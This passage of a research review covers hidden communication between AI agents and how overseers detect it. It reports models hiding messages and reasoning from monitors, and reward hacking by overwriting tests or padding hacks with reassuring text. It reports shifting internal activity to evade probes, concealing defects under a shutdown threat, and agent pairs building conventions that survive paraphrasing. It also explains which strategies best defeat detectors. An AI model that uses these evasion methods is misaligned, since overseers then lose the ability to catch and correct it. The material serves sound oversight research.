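To get past a word filter, a model mainly has to find a substitute for the filtered words. Once the coin-flip model had one, it answered 98% of problems correctly and received almost no penalty. An obvious code doesn't work against a monitor that reads for meaning. When Schulz and colleagues put a string of meaningless code words in front of an ordinary answer, the monitor gave it an average score of 9.9 out of 10. The sender also has to make the text look natural, and how hard that is depends on what the text has to do.

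A model can pass on a known value accurately without raising much suspicion. Among the untrained models, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash conveyed 87% of its values with an average suspicion of 1.2, about the level of ordinary text. But Schulz and colleagues found essentially no combination of model and scheme that was both accurate and inconspicuous for hidden reasoning on ordinary questions.

Many colluding agents would only need to hide a message, which is easier than hiding their reasoning. In the security simulation, the sender already knew which connection was malicious, so it had nothing to work out in the message. An agent that can plan privately can send only the conclusion. The difficulty of hiding reasoning helps the overseer mainly when it reads the agents' chains of thought as well as their messages, or when the agents have to work out a plan together in messages it reads.

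However, Schulz and colleagues supplied the code, so the sender and receiver did not have to agree on one. Either a program decoded the text using the scheme, or a fresh copy of the model received the text with a description of the scheme. The hundred steps for messaging were therefore spent learning to write in a known code, and the coin-flip runs suggest that discovering one can take much longer.

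A model can also learn to use a hidden channel before it learns to make the channel hard to notice. The 397-billion-parameter model had a working channel by step 30, but its texts averaged 5.2 for suspicion over the run and still scored around 4 when training stopped at step 40. The score was falling, so more training might have hidden the channel better. During this run, though, a developer who investigated middling scores would have had a fair chance of finding it.

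### Making a language-model monitor stronger

Better instructions can make the same monitor harder to fool. Schulz and colleagues tested one formatting scheme on GPT-5-mini under three sets of instructions. The monitor judged 91% of encoded texts inconspicuous under the basic instructions, 76% under a version for unfinished answers and 64% under the only version that mentioned hidden information. The texts differed between the three tests, so the wording may not account for the whole change. No model was being trained against the monitor, so the result doesn't show how a sender would adapt.

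Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, varied the monitor during training. They studied reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a loophole instead of doing the task. Their main experiment gave a 4-billion-parameter model hard programming problems and let it overwrite the tests that checked its code. The researchers could identify every hack themselves, so they knew whether the model had stopped hacking or was hacking undetected. They ran each condition ten times.

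Most runs still ended in hacking when an ordinary language-model judge penalised suspected hacks. The model learned to add reassuring text to its hacks. Blocks of explanation followed the code in 29% of hacks with the judge, compared with 5% without a monitor, and the judge was slightly less accurate on hacks that had them.

Wong and colleagues then compared four judges that had performed about equally well before training. The more capable judges lost less accuracy as the model adapted, and the models trained under them hacked less and programmed better. With GLM 5.1 as judge, the trained model solved 19.4% of test problems without hacking, compared with 12.7% with the weaker Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict made Qwen better but GLM worse.

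Replacing the judge after the model had learned to evade it helped less. In the first three runs against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The other three judges weren't used in those runs, but their accuracy on the same outputs still fell by 30% to 34%. If a developer strengthens an overseer only after trouble appears, the agents' existing tricks may partly work on the new one too.

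Some of the damage came from the monitor's errors being predictable. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors that knew the truth but gave the wrong verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher initial accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. With the 90%-accurate version, hacking earned an average reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt about 1.25. A real judge's average accuracy doesn't guarantee that honesty will earn more, since the model can move towards the cases the judge gets wrong. Cundy and Gleave's lying models had also moved towards the cases their detector got wrong.

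### Heavier penalties and more alarms

Wong and colleagues also varied how much the monitor's verdicts counted toward the reward and how easily it raised an alarm. When penalties were light or rare, the model hacked without trying to evade the monitor. Hacking became less common as the monitor's share of the reward grew (correlation −0.65). This roughly matches the earlier calculation, which used invented numbers.

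Models also learned to evade more under stronger pressure, at least against probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The model first exploited mistakes the probe already made and later shifted its internal activity to lower the probe's score. The shift tended to be larger when the monitor's score made up more of the reward, but the correlation was weak (−0.24, where a more negative shift means more evasion). The judges' share of the reward varied too little for a similar analysis. Under the heaviest of the penalties proportional to the monitor's score, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers.

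A model could learn to evade a probe even when the probe kept it from hacking. One probe, trained on hacks from three earlier runs, suppressed hacking in new runs that presented the problems in a different order. But the model's internal activity still shifted away from this probe about as much as it had from an ordinary one. Judging by behaviour alone would miss that the probe was becoming less reliable.

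Discarding suspicious attempts from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the internal shift. It did not stop the model from exploiting the probe's existing mistakes, and it made no difference with the language-model judges. Easier problems also reduced hacking. Without any monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in hacking, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set, presumably because honest attempts earned more reward on easier problems.

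Wong and colleagues got their best result for stricter oversight on another task, writing biographies, where the model could score higher by inventing facts. An ordinary judge made no difference. A more capable judge with a lower threshold for raising an alarm, combined with easier examples, completely suppressed the inventions. The better judge and the lower threshold were both necessary. Across all their experiments, however, no method removed reward hacking entirely without some loss of performance.

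When a model overwrites its tests, the evidence is in its code, and the judge only has to recognise it. A hidden message gives the judge much less to find, so improving the judge might help less. But colluding agents depend on each other, so a penalty that disrupts their shared signals could stop both. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026), a study of steganographic collusion in multi-agent reinforcement learning, aims to make covert protocols too difficult to sustain but does not claim to eliminate them.

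### Whether the behaviour fell or only its detection

A monitor's score can fall to zero whether misbehaviour is rare or nearly universal. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it could hack by writing code to fit the one visible test. Their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model had settled on its final answer, because a hack is available from the start. The median score ended at zero in all six runs with these monitors, but the share of hacked answers ranged from 9% to 94%.

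The spread was almost as wide among runs that differed only in random seed. In the worst runs, the model opened with generic planning and filler, delaying the hack until after the point the monitor checked. Zhou and Tao could see the difference because they ran the code against additional tests that the model had not seen.

A low detection rate can also have causes other than the monitor. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a flawed task reward can itself make reasoning harder to monitor. The monitor in that study flagged only 18% of hacking attempts on average. Experiments on stricter oversight therefore need a comparison run without the monitor. Otherwise, researchers may attribute concealment to the penalty when it would have developed anyway.

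The natural test for collusion is whether the receiver recovers the secret message, but this can mislead too. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to hide messages in 7,200 texts, then tried to extract them with fixed programs and with model decoders. The programs found 168 messages that the decoders had missed. On one set of 158 texts, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. If training against a monitor made a weak receiver fail, a stronger one could still recover the messages.

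A receiver can produce the correct hidden message without reading all of it from the text. When Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts, Gemini returned the original message in 44 cases and the altered one in four, apparently because it was filling in what the message ought to have been. To find out whether the text still carries a secret, experimenters need to change the text and see whether the receiver's answer changes with it, as Dineen and colleagues did when they swapped summaries.

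Concealment may also begin before any monitor penalises it. In one experiment in *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), a model with about 120 billion parameters learned from synthetic documents to hide product defects from customers. The documents then described a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. They contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and training did not penalise the chain of thought. The model still denied defects and made its reasoning harder to read, so the monitor caught only 39.5% of its deceptive answers. After 700 more training steps aimed at making its reasoning easier to monitor, the model admitted defects more often, and the monitor caught a larger share of the remaining deception.

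## When the overseer reads or rewrites every message

Agents can adapt to an overseer without training. In Dineen and colleagues' security simulation, the Sol agents learned to leak the malicious connection using only the record of their earlier rounds, which the monitor never saw.

Sol was the receiver and the monitor in every game, and the results depended heavily on which model was the sender.

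| Sender | Final messages delivered | Receiver's accuracy | Accuracy without its history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 98.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 100% | 96.2% | 26.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 36.9% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.4% | 21.9% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 3.8% | 30.6% |

Guessing would give 25%. Sol and Terra got the secret across in all ten of their games, while the Opus figure averages three successes and seven failures. Sonnet's last figure is higher than its accuracy because a receiver without history could still guess correctly when the monitor had blocked the message.

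Success also depended on the set-up. In an earlier study, where researchers told the sender to keep the secret, only two of twenty Sol pairs formed a channel that met the study's criterion. The public report, the monitor and the sender's feedback all varied across the early studies, so it is hard to know which conditions matter most.

### A convention that only the pair knows

After the games, the researchers compared the 320 final messages from Sol and Terra with the public report. They set aside 92 that the monitor had passed but a more careful one might have questioned. Most of these made small claims that the report did not clearly support, and four contained a pattern that gave away the answer to anyone who noticed it. The other 228 messages added nothing to the report, yet the receiver still identified the malicious connection from 220 of them, compared with 63 when it didn't have its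 history. A better monitor would have caught some of the messages, but even a perfect fact-checker would have passed most of the ones that carried the secret.

The pair passed the information through a convention they had built up. A sender may word its summary slightly differently depending on the secret. At first the receiver can only guess what the differences mean, but each correct guess links a wording to a connection, and the sender can then reuse that wording.

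Dineen and colleagues isolated the role of feedback in their simpler experiment, in which the sender picks one of four ready-made sentences. They stopped 20 games between Sol agents after eight rounds, when accuracy was 53.8%, and continued each game both with and without further feedback. By round 24, accuracy was 87.5% with feedback and 58.1% without it, even though the agents had exchanged the same number of messages in both versions.

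Accuracy depended on both agents' memories. In the same experiment, pairs that kept their histories reached 94.7%. When the researchers wiped the receiver's history throughout the game, accuracy was at chance, and when they wiped the sender's, it was 38.8%. Pairs with a wiped sender did better than chance mainly because the sender kept choosing the same sentence for one of the four values.

Experience with one pair doesn't help much in decoding another. In another early study, the sender was allowed to signal through its wording, and the receiver decoded 107 of 112 final messages. When the researchers gave the receiver the history of a different game between the same two models, its accuracy fell to 19.6%. A monitor that had watched many other Sol pairs might therefore not have read this one much better.

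### Rewriting as a defence

If agents hide a message in their choice of words, an overseer could use a paraphraser to change those words. The overseer doesn't need to know the code, or even whether there is one.

Roger and Greenblatt (2023) ran an early systematic test of this idea in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*. They wrote programs that used language models, mostly GPT-4, to hide a random string of bits in an answer to a question. The weaker GPT-3.5 then rewrote the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the string. Rewriting almost always left fewer than 2 recoverable bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. It had little effect on the quality of answers to mathematics questions but reduced performance by 8% on a set of more open-ended instructions.

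Roger and Greenblatt deliberately used a paraphraser weaker than the sender, reasoning that one able to read the hidden message might preserve it. But a weaker model can't always find a substitute for the sender's choices. If the sender illustrates an abstract idea with an unusual example, that choice may carry information, and the paraphraser may be unable to produce another example that works as well. In a computer program, it may be unable to determine whether two steps can be safely swapped.

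They also let the paraphraser "play second". They expected developers to freeze the main model and then train a paraphraser against it, so they left out encodings that exploited a particular paraphraser's habits. This is a fair assumption if the senders have finished learning.

In a side experiment, Roger and Greenblatt gave the sender a limited way to respond to oversight. The encoding program checked whether each answer would look suspicious and, if so, sent an ordinary answer instead. Their most blatant scheme had previously failed this check, but with this change it got an average of 2 bits through the paraphraser without a suspicion penalty. That would be far too little for a long chain of hidden reasoning, which was their main concern, but it is exactly enough to identify one of four connections.

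### Before learning or after it

Dineen and colleagues tested rewriting in both orders. Their paraphraser, another copy of Sol, saw only the public report and the message. It rewrote messages after the monitor had approved them, and neither agent knew about the rewriting.

They first applied it to the final messages of the ten finished Sol games. The receivers kept their histories, which contained only the original wording. Correct answers fell from 158 to 72 out of 160 (98.8% to 45%), and the drop was statistically significant in nine of the ten games.

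They then ran three new games with the paraphraser in place from the first exchange. The sender remembered what it had written, while the receiver saw and remembered only the rewritten version. Each game had a counterpart with the same sequence of secrets and no rewriting. Receivers in the games with rewriting were behind at round 20, but by round 60 they answered 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% correctly, compared with 100% in all three counterparts. Wiping the receiver's history cut the scores to two, zero and six out of 16, so these pairs too had built up a convention.

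Roger and Greenblatt's formula for the capacity of a hidden channel gives a better sense of the difference. Suppose a message hides n bits, the decoder recovers all of them a fraction f of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over the other possibilities. The message then carries

C = n − f · log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) · log₂((2ⁿ − 1) / (1 − f))

bits. With four connections, n is 2, so perfect recovery gives 2 bits and guessing gives 0. Applied to the Sol games, the formula gives these values:

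| Channel | Accuracy | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| Established, not rewritten | 98.8% | 1.9 |
| Established, then rewritten | 45% | 0.14 |
| Learned under rewriting (three games pooled) | 83.3% | 1.1 |

A developer who tested the paraphraser only on senders that had already been trained would conclude that it removed more than 90% of the leak. When the agents trained with the paraphraser in place, it removed a little under half. The messages were about 110 characters long, so 1.1 bits per message is around 10 bits per kilobyte, three times the limit that Roger and Greenblatt reported. The models and tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but their 2023 figure is not a safe upper limit for agents that train with a paraphraser in place.

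The sender didn't need to see the rewritten messages to learn from them. A paraphraser that rewrites similar messages in similar ways will turn some differences between the originals into consistent differences between the rewrites. The receiver can learn to use those differences, and its choices show the sender which ones survive the rewriting. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not test it directly.

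Three games is a very small sample, and the rewriting was not always faithful. In 45 of the 160 rewrites of finished games, the paraphraser changed logs that were available or awaiting review into logs under active review. It made 74 such changes in the three games with continuous rewriting. Some of the information could therefore have passed through changed facts, which a better paraphraser would not introduce. The researchers found only ten final checks in these games where the original and the rewrite gave the same facts and both stayed within the report. The receiver got nine of them right, compared with two without its history. But it also got six right when it saw a standard reply that was the same for every secret, so these ten cases are weak evidence either way.

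Rewriting disrupted the finished channels even when it preserved the facts. In those 28 cases, correct answers fell from 28 to 12. The paraphraser was the same model as the agents, although Roger and Greenblatt advise using a weaker one. It isn't clear that a weaker model would have done better here, since the paraphraser lacked the agents' history and couldn't have read the code anyway.

### When to introduce the paraphraser

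*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) anticipated part of this problem for models that write out their reasoning. If a paraphraser is present during training, the model may learn codes that survive paraphrasing. The paper suggests training without the paraphraser and adding it only at deployment. If the model learns to encode its reasoning even without a paraphraser in training, developers could train with one paraphraser and deploy another that is as different as possible.

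Using the paraphraser during training could also help keep the model's reasoning readable. If the reasoning drifts into a private language, a paraphraser that can't follow it will garble it, and the model will do worse on its task. But training with the paraphraser could also encourage codes that survive rewriting.

Holding the paraphraser back until deployment works best if the model has stopped learning by then. The Sol agents had fixed parameters, as deployed agents would, and still learned to communicate through a paraphraser they had never encountered. A new paraphraser would probably disrupt the old convention, but agents that keep their histories and see the result of each round may be able to develop another. Developers could clear the histories regularly, although the agents would also lose anything legitimate they had learned about working together. Clearing the histories also wouldn't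 remove codes that rest on shared expectations. In one of the successful Opus games, a receiver with no history still identified 13 of 16 connections.

Rewriting messages can also make agents fail at their tasks more often. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a test with ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The agents tried to write each of four small programs ten times. Without paraphrasing, 15 of the 40 attempts succeeded fully. That fell to four when a paraphraser rewrote messages without context, and to three when it took the context into account. Some covert channels remained even with paraphrasing.

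Developers also use paraphrasing to test for hidden content. According to *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic is the only leading developer to have publicly reported a check for encoded reasoning. Anthropic collects reasoning from a model trained by reinforcement learning and has another model paraphrase it. It then trains separate copies of the original base model on the unaltered and paraphrased text. If the copy trained on the unaltered text does better, the original wording may have carried extra information.

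Anwar and colleagues argue that both outcomes are hard to interpret. A difference could arise because the paraphraser dropped legitimate steps. Finding no difference could mean that the code survived the rewriting, or that the base model never learned to use it. The three Sol pairs that learned under rewriting show that a code can realistically survive it.

### What an overseer with the full history could recover

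The monitor in the security simulation used the same underlying model as the receiver but had none of its experience. Giving it that experience is an obvious next step, and some side analyses by Dineen and colleagues suggest how much it might help.

The researchers wrote a simple decoder for the experiment with four ready-made sentences. Using only the receiver's past successes, it counted which guess had most often earned positive feedback for each sentence. In 30 games with Sonnet as the sender and Sol as the receiver, the decoder recovered 61.3% of the final values, compared with 64.7% for the receiver. By counting the same way, an overseer with the receiver's log could have read this code almost as well as the receiver did.

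Free text is harder because a message may use new wording. But the receiver in the security simulation needed only its last eight rounds. Another copy of Sol given those rounds and the same message would have the same information, so it should give much the same answers. The researchers did not test such a copy as a monitor.

A developer may also know the secrets, since they appear in the sender's instructions. Dineen and colleagues matched each game's final sentences to the true values, then used the result to decode messages from round four. This decoder was 9.7 percentage points more accurate than the receiver had been in that round. Most of the advantage came from the nine games that ended with perfect accuracy. The early messages in those games varied with the secret before the receiver could reliably tell what they meant. Because the decoder relied on messages from later in the game,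 an investigator could use it on stored logs, but a live overseer at round four could not.

An overseer with only the past messages, and no record of choices, outcomes or secrets, would have much less evidence. It could look for unusual patterns across many messages, but these wouldn't show which wording stood for which connection.

Anwar and colleagues provide a way to measure what the overseer is missing. They compare the receiver with a "sentinel", a trusted agent of similar ability that does not know the code. For each, they measure how much the message improves its performance on a chosen task, such as guessing the secret. If the improvements are I_rec for the receiver and I_sen for the sentinel, the normalised steganographic gap is

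gap = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

A gap of 0 means the sentinel gets as much from the message as the receiver does, and a gap of 1 means the sentinel gets nothing. In the Sol games, a copy of the receiver without its history can serve as the sentinel. If chance is the baseline, the message improves the receiver's accuracy by 73.8 points and the sentinel's by 1.2, so the gap is about 0.98.

The gap between the receiver and the sentinel closes when both know the code. Anwar and colleagues trained models to track a coin using different sets of codewords, then tested how well each could use another's reasoning. The gap was near 0 when the receiver and sentinel were the same model, and 0.92 when the receiver used the largest set and the sentinel had learned none. The number of missing codewords did not fully determine the gap, which was 0.29 in one pairing and 0.70 in another, although the sentinel was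 missing two codewords in both. These models learned their codewords through training, so the experiment does not show whether an overseer could work out a pair's code by reading its message history.

*The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) uses a game that comes closer to this situation. One player gives hints to help a partner guess a three-digit code, and an eavesdropper tries to guess it too. The partners share four keywords that the eavesdropper doesn't know. She sees every earlier code and its hints, though, so she can gradually infer what each digit stands for. She wins if she guesses two codes correctly. However, the partners have their keywords from the start, and everyone knows that the hints are coded. An overseer of colluding agents would have to notice a convention still forming inside ordinary work.

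No published experiment appears to have given the monitor in a collusion game the pair's full history. Dineen and colleagues leave open whether language models could make the same deductions from stored conversations as their decoders did. Even if they could, an overseer might find it hard to know what to object to, because long-term partners also develop harmless shorthand that is clearer to someone who has read their history. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that a positive gap could reflect either deliberate hiding or an ordinary difference in what two agents understand. Their measure also depends on choosing the right task, and a receiver that recognised the test could deliberately do badly.

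### An overseer that learns alongside the pair

An overseer could also improve as the agents do. Anwar and colleagues tested two ways of strengthening the sentinel while keeping the sender fixed. In the first, they made the sentinel think longer about reasoning that contained codewords. As thinking time increased, the gap narrowed and the sentinel worked out the codewords more often.

In the second, they trained a small model to rewrite the reasoning so that the sentinel could understand it, with a penalty if the rewriting changed the receiver's answer. This nearly eliminated the gap. The receiver got as much from the text as before, and the sentinel now got almost as much. An overseer that can make a hidden message readable has direct evidence of collusion, which it might miss if it only scrambled the message.

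A fixed reader can fall behind a sender that keeps learning. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on them from its own summaries. The tone of the summaries carried information about the correct decision, but the untrained base model could read the tone just as well, and both models decided correctly about 88% of the time. They note that in a similar experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, the model also began with a tone-based code that anyone could read. After much more training, it moved to a private code that the base model could not fully use.

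None of these experiments let a sender, a receiver and an overseer all learn from the same exchanges. An overseer that saw every message and outcome in the security simulation would start each round with the same evidence as the receiver. But a blocked message scores zero, and the sender remembers the wording and the result, so it would learn from every correct intervention which wording to avoid.

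## Training the detector and the sender in turns

An overseer can in turn learn from whatever the sender tries next. Researchers have studied this contest longest with photographs. A sender hides a message by changing some of a photograph's pixels, and a steganalyser tries to tell altered photographs from untouched ones. Each side then adapts to the other. The researchers know which photographs contain a message, so they can measure exactly how well each side is doing. They usually average two kinds of error:

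P_e = (P_fa + P_md) / 2,

where P_fa is the share of innocent photographs that the detector flags and P_md is the share of hidden messages it misses. A detector that only guesses has an error of 50%.

### Three networks

*Steganography using a 3-player game* (Yedroudj, Comby and Chaumont, 2020) traces this kind of training to two programs from 2011 and 2012, each of which alternated between adapting the sender to the detector and updating the detector. In 2016, Abadi and Andersen built a toy encryption system from three neural networks, and other groups soon applied the idea to images.

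In the image version, a network called Alice hides a message, Bob extracts it and Eve judges whether an image contains one. Alice and Bob are on the same side, so there are three networks but only two teams. Alice's training minimises

L_Alice = λ_A · d(x, y) + λ_B · L_Bob − λ_E · L_Eve.

The first term is the visible difference between the original image x and the altered image y. L_Bob measures Bob's mistakes in reading the message, L_Eve measures Eve's mistakes in judging images, and the λs are weights. Alice therefore does well when Bob can read the message and Eve cannot spot it, much like colluding agents who earn a task reward minus a penalty, but here Eve also learns. The training program updates Alice and Bob for a while with Eve frozen, then updates Eve on their latest images with them frozen, and repeats this many times.

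A person who wants to hide messages trains all three networks in private, keeps Alice and gives Bob to the recipient. Eve is used only for training, and a real warden may be better at detecting messages. Yedroudj and colleagues found that two well-known systems from 2017 and 2018 were very easy to detect if the warden knew how they worked. Neither used a secret key, so they hid every message in the same way. Both systems also produced fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files cannot store. The research teams had missed how easy their systems were to detect, partly because they tested them with an unsuitable detector. A sender that evades the detector it trained against can still be caught by a different one, and an overseer trained only against its own senders can presumably miss messages from others.

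### When the best hiding place becomes a bad choice

Before neural networks became dominant, senders usually hid messages by changing the busiest parts of a picture, such as sharp edges, where small changes are hard to notice. Schöttle and Böhme, in *Game Theory and Adaptive Steganography*, point out that the detector can find those parts too. In one set of measurements they cite, it could recover more than 98% of the likely hiding places from the altered image, which would let it focus its search there.

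They analyse the smallest version of this game. An image has two positions, one busier than the other. The sender changes one of them, and the detector can inspect only one. These invented error rates show how the game works:

| | Detector inspects busy part | Detector inspects smooth part |
|---|---|---|
| Sender uses busy part | 40% | 50% |
| Sender uses smooth part | 50% | 20% |

Suppose the sender starts by using only the busy part. The detector inspects that part and reduces its error to 40%. The sender then moves to the smooth part, which the detector isn't inspecting, and the error rises to 50%. The detector follows and the error falls to 20%, so the sender goes back to the busy part and the detector follows again. Each move is the best response to the last one, but the two sides keep repeating the same moves.

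The solution is for each side to choose at random. If the sender uses the busy part 75% of the time, the detector's error is 42.5% wherever it looks. Once the detector adapted, always using the busy part would leave the error at 40%, and splitting evenly between the two parts would leave it at 35%. The detector should also inspect the busy part 75% of the time. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The equilibrium is called mixed because the strategies are probabilities. *Steganography and Probabilistic Risk Analysis* (Omego, Rahman and Nebel, 2024) gives the general rule that every option a player uses in equilibrium must have the same expected value for that player. If one option had a higher value, the player would use it more often.

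Schöttle and Böhme prove that their model has exactly one equilibrium, which is mixed. Always choosing the best hiding place is optimal only if perfect hiding is possible or the detector cannot tell which places are best. In practice, neither is true, and the best strategy lies somewhere between always choosing the best place and choosing places uniformly at random.

This means that the most natural-sounding code is a poor choice for colluding agents if the overseer expects it. A sender that anticipates this will sometimes use a cruder code, which would be easier to catch if the overseer were checking for it. The overseer therefore has to keep checking for crude codes even after they become rare, or they will become safe to use.

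### A detector that recovers and then forgets

Shi, Tondi and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding*, measured the same problem with real detectors. Their sender could set aside any share of each image, from none (ordinary hiding) to all of it, for changes designed to fool a particular neural network. The detector's designer knew the method but had to guess the share when preparing training images.

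The researchers used 10,000 photographs and tried 21 settings each for the sender and the detector. They trained one detector for each setting and tested it against the sender's output at every setting. Two settings are enough to show the pattern. The figures are the shares of hidden messages each detector missed.

| Detector trained on | Ordinary hiding | Strong evasion (75% of the image) |
|---|---|---|
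| Ordinary hiding | 24.0% | 99.6% |
| Strong evasion | 99.8% | 0.1% |

A detector trained on ordinary hiding misses about a quarter of the messages hidden that way. If the sender switches to strong evasion, the detector misses almost all of them. A detector trained on the new images misses only one message in a thousand, but it is useless against ordinary hiding, so the sender can go back to the original method.

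If developers retrain an overseer only on the senders' latest messages, it could have the same weakness. Its detection rate would recover after each retraining, so the developers might not notice that it could no longer catch an older code. Shi and colleagues tested fixed settings against one another rather than retraining the two sides in turns, and the sender always designed its changes to fool the original detector. A sender that targeted each new detector might do better.

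### What the contest costs the detector

Shi and colleagues then worked out the equilibrium, the point where the contest would settle if both sides chose well. The detector tries to minimise its overall error P_e, while the sender tries only to maximise missed messages and gains nothing when the detector flags an innocent photograph. But the false-alarm rate depends only on how the designer trained the detector, so the sender cannot change it. Maximising missed messages therefore also maximises the detector's overall error. This makes the contest zero-sum, meaning one side's gain is the other's loss, and the equilibrium is easier to find than is normal when two sides have different goals.

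For such games, the minimax theorem says that

max over p_A of min over p_D of P_e = min over p_D of max over p_A of P_e,

where p_A and p_D are the probabilities with which the sender and the detector choose their settings. The sender gets the same result whether it has to commit to its probabilities first or second, and standard methods can compute the answer.

There was no equilibrium in which each side stuck to a single setting. Shi and colleagues calculated the mixed equilibrium twice, first with evenly spaced settings and then with more of them at the low end, where results changed fastest.

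| | No evasion | Equilibrium, even spacing | Equilibrium, finer at low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 20.9% | 30.8% | 29.0% |
| Messages missed | 24.0% | 42.9% | 36.3% |
| Sender uses ordinary hiding | 100% | 47.6% | 76.7% |

The sender does better than it would without evasion, but much worse than it does against a detector that has never seen evasion. It uses strong evasion for most of the remaining messages. The detector's designer mainly uses versions trained on light evasion, which handle both extremes tolerably. With evenly spaced settings, the overall error could be as high as 37.8% if the designer had to commit to one, so varying the setting unpredictably lowers the error by several percentage points.

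The designer may do better still by training one detector on a mixture of settings. Shi and colleagues combined training images in the equilibrium proportions and tested the resulting detector against a sender playing its equilibrium strategy. With evenly spaced settings, the overall error fell from 30.8% to 20.7%, roughly its level before any evasion. With the finer settings, it only fell from 29.0% to 28.8%. Neither test allowed the sender to respond to the new detector. Shi and colleagues left that for later because it would take an enormous amount of computing.

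These messages are also far larger than colluding agents would need. Each photograph had about 262,000 pixels and carried 0.4 bits per pixel, or roughly 105,000 bits, while the agents in the security simulation needed only two bits. The photograph experiments show how the detector and the sender affect each other, but the error rates are probably lower than an overseer would have when looking for much smaller messages.

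### Keeping every earlier detector

A sender can avoid going round in circles if it prepares for old detectors as well as the latest one. Bernard, Bas and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Optimization of min max Steganographic Game*, give the sender a growing collection of detectors. In each round, the sender produces candidate images that carry its message and chooses

z* = arg min over z of max over f in F of f(z),

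where F is the collection so far and f(z) is how strongly detector f suspects image z. For each candidate, the sender looks at the detector most likely to catch it. It then picks the candidate with the lowest of these scores. A new detector trains on the chosen images and joins the collection, and the next round begins.

The sender follows a min-max rule, minimising its worst case across the collection of detectors. It can't simply return to an old disguise, because the detector that learned to catch that disguise is still in the collection. Bernard and colleagues report that the procedure converges on an effective hiding method if the collection represents a rich enough range of detectors and the sender has some way of evading any single one.

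The procedure was designed to help the sender, and it raised the detection error for both kinds of image. With heavily compressed images, the error rose from 7.1% to 20.7% after eight rounds, so the detector was still right about four times out of five. With lightly compressed images, it rose from 23.4% to 49.2% by the third round, which is almost as bad as guessing.

An overseer could use the same idea and flag a message whenever any of its past versions would have flagged it. That would cover both settings in Shi and colleagues' example, since one detector catches ordinary hiding and the other catches strong evasion. But the false alarms would add up. If ten versions each flagged 1% of honest messages independently, together they would flag nearly 10%. Training a single detector on examples from every round avoids some of these false alarms, but the detector might not learn any round's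 examples very well.

### Five codes out of fifty

The more codes the senders can find, the more codes an overseer has to recognise. In the invented example from earlier, honest agents earn 0.45. With a penalty weight of 1, agents that collude secretly earn 0.9 minus the rate at which the overseer detects them. If they use ten encoding schemes equally often and the overseer recognises five, it catches half of their messages and they earn 0.4. This is less than honest agents earn, so training steers the agents away from hidden collusion.

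Now suppose the agents find another 40 schemes. The overseer still recognises the same five, now out of 50. Hidden collusion earns 0.8, so training brings it back even though the overseer has not become any worse. To deter collusion again, the overseer would have to recognise at least 23 of the 50 schemes.

The first calculation also assumes that the agents cannot tell which five schemes the overseer recognises. If they can, they will use one of the others and earn the full 0.9. Training against a fixed overseer would tend to teach them which schemes to avoid. An overseer that can look for only five schemes at a time would have to change them at random to keep its detection rate at 50%. If it always looked for the five that the agents had used most recently, they could switch to the other five each time.

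A co-trained overseer can learn to detect new schemes as they appear, so timing also matters. Suppose it detects each new scheme after a delay and catches every message from then on. Agents that keep using the scheme earn 0.9 per message before the overseer detects it and −0.1 afterwards. They average more than the 0.45 that honest messages earn only if they send more than 55% of their messages before detection. But agents that return to honest messages as soon as the overseer catches them earn 0.9 until then and 0.45 afterwards. However short the delay, they earn more than honest agents, provided that looking for a new scheme doesn't reduce their reward.

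To find a new code, agents have to try unfamiliar wording and agree on what it means, and most attempts will fail. If this takes much longer than detecting a code, co-training could make collusion too rare to be worth learning. Skaf and colleagues' coin-flip runs suggest that discovery can be slow, but the Sol agents in the security simulation found a code within a few dozen rounds. Neither experiment had an overseer that learned.

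### When repeated retraining settles down

Retraining does not have to end in a cycle. Researchers who study performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the data it later sees, have worked out when repeated retraining settles down. Developers deploy a model, people or programs react to it, and the developers retrain the model on the resulting data. Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, prove that this process converges if

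ε < γ / β.

In terms of an overseer, the symbols mean the following:

- ε is the senders' sensitivity. If the overseer's parameters move by some distance, the distribution of the senders' messages moves by at most ε times that distance.
- γ is the minimum curvature of the overseer's loss, the quantity that its training minimises. A positive γ means that the loss is bowl-shaped (strongly convex) and has one clear minimum.
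- β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the messages change.

When the condition holds, each round of retraining multiplies the overseer's distance from its final setting by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance to about a thousandth of its original size or less. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that if the factor is greater than one, retraining can move the overseer further away each time.

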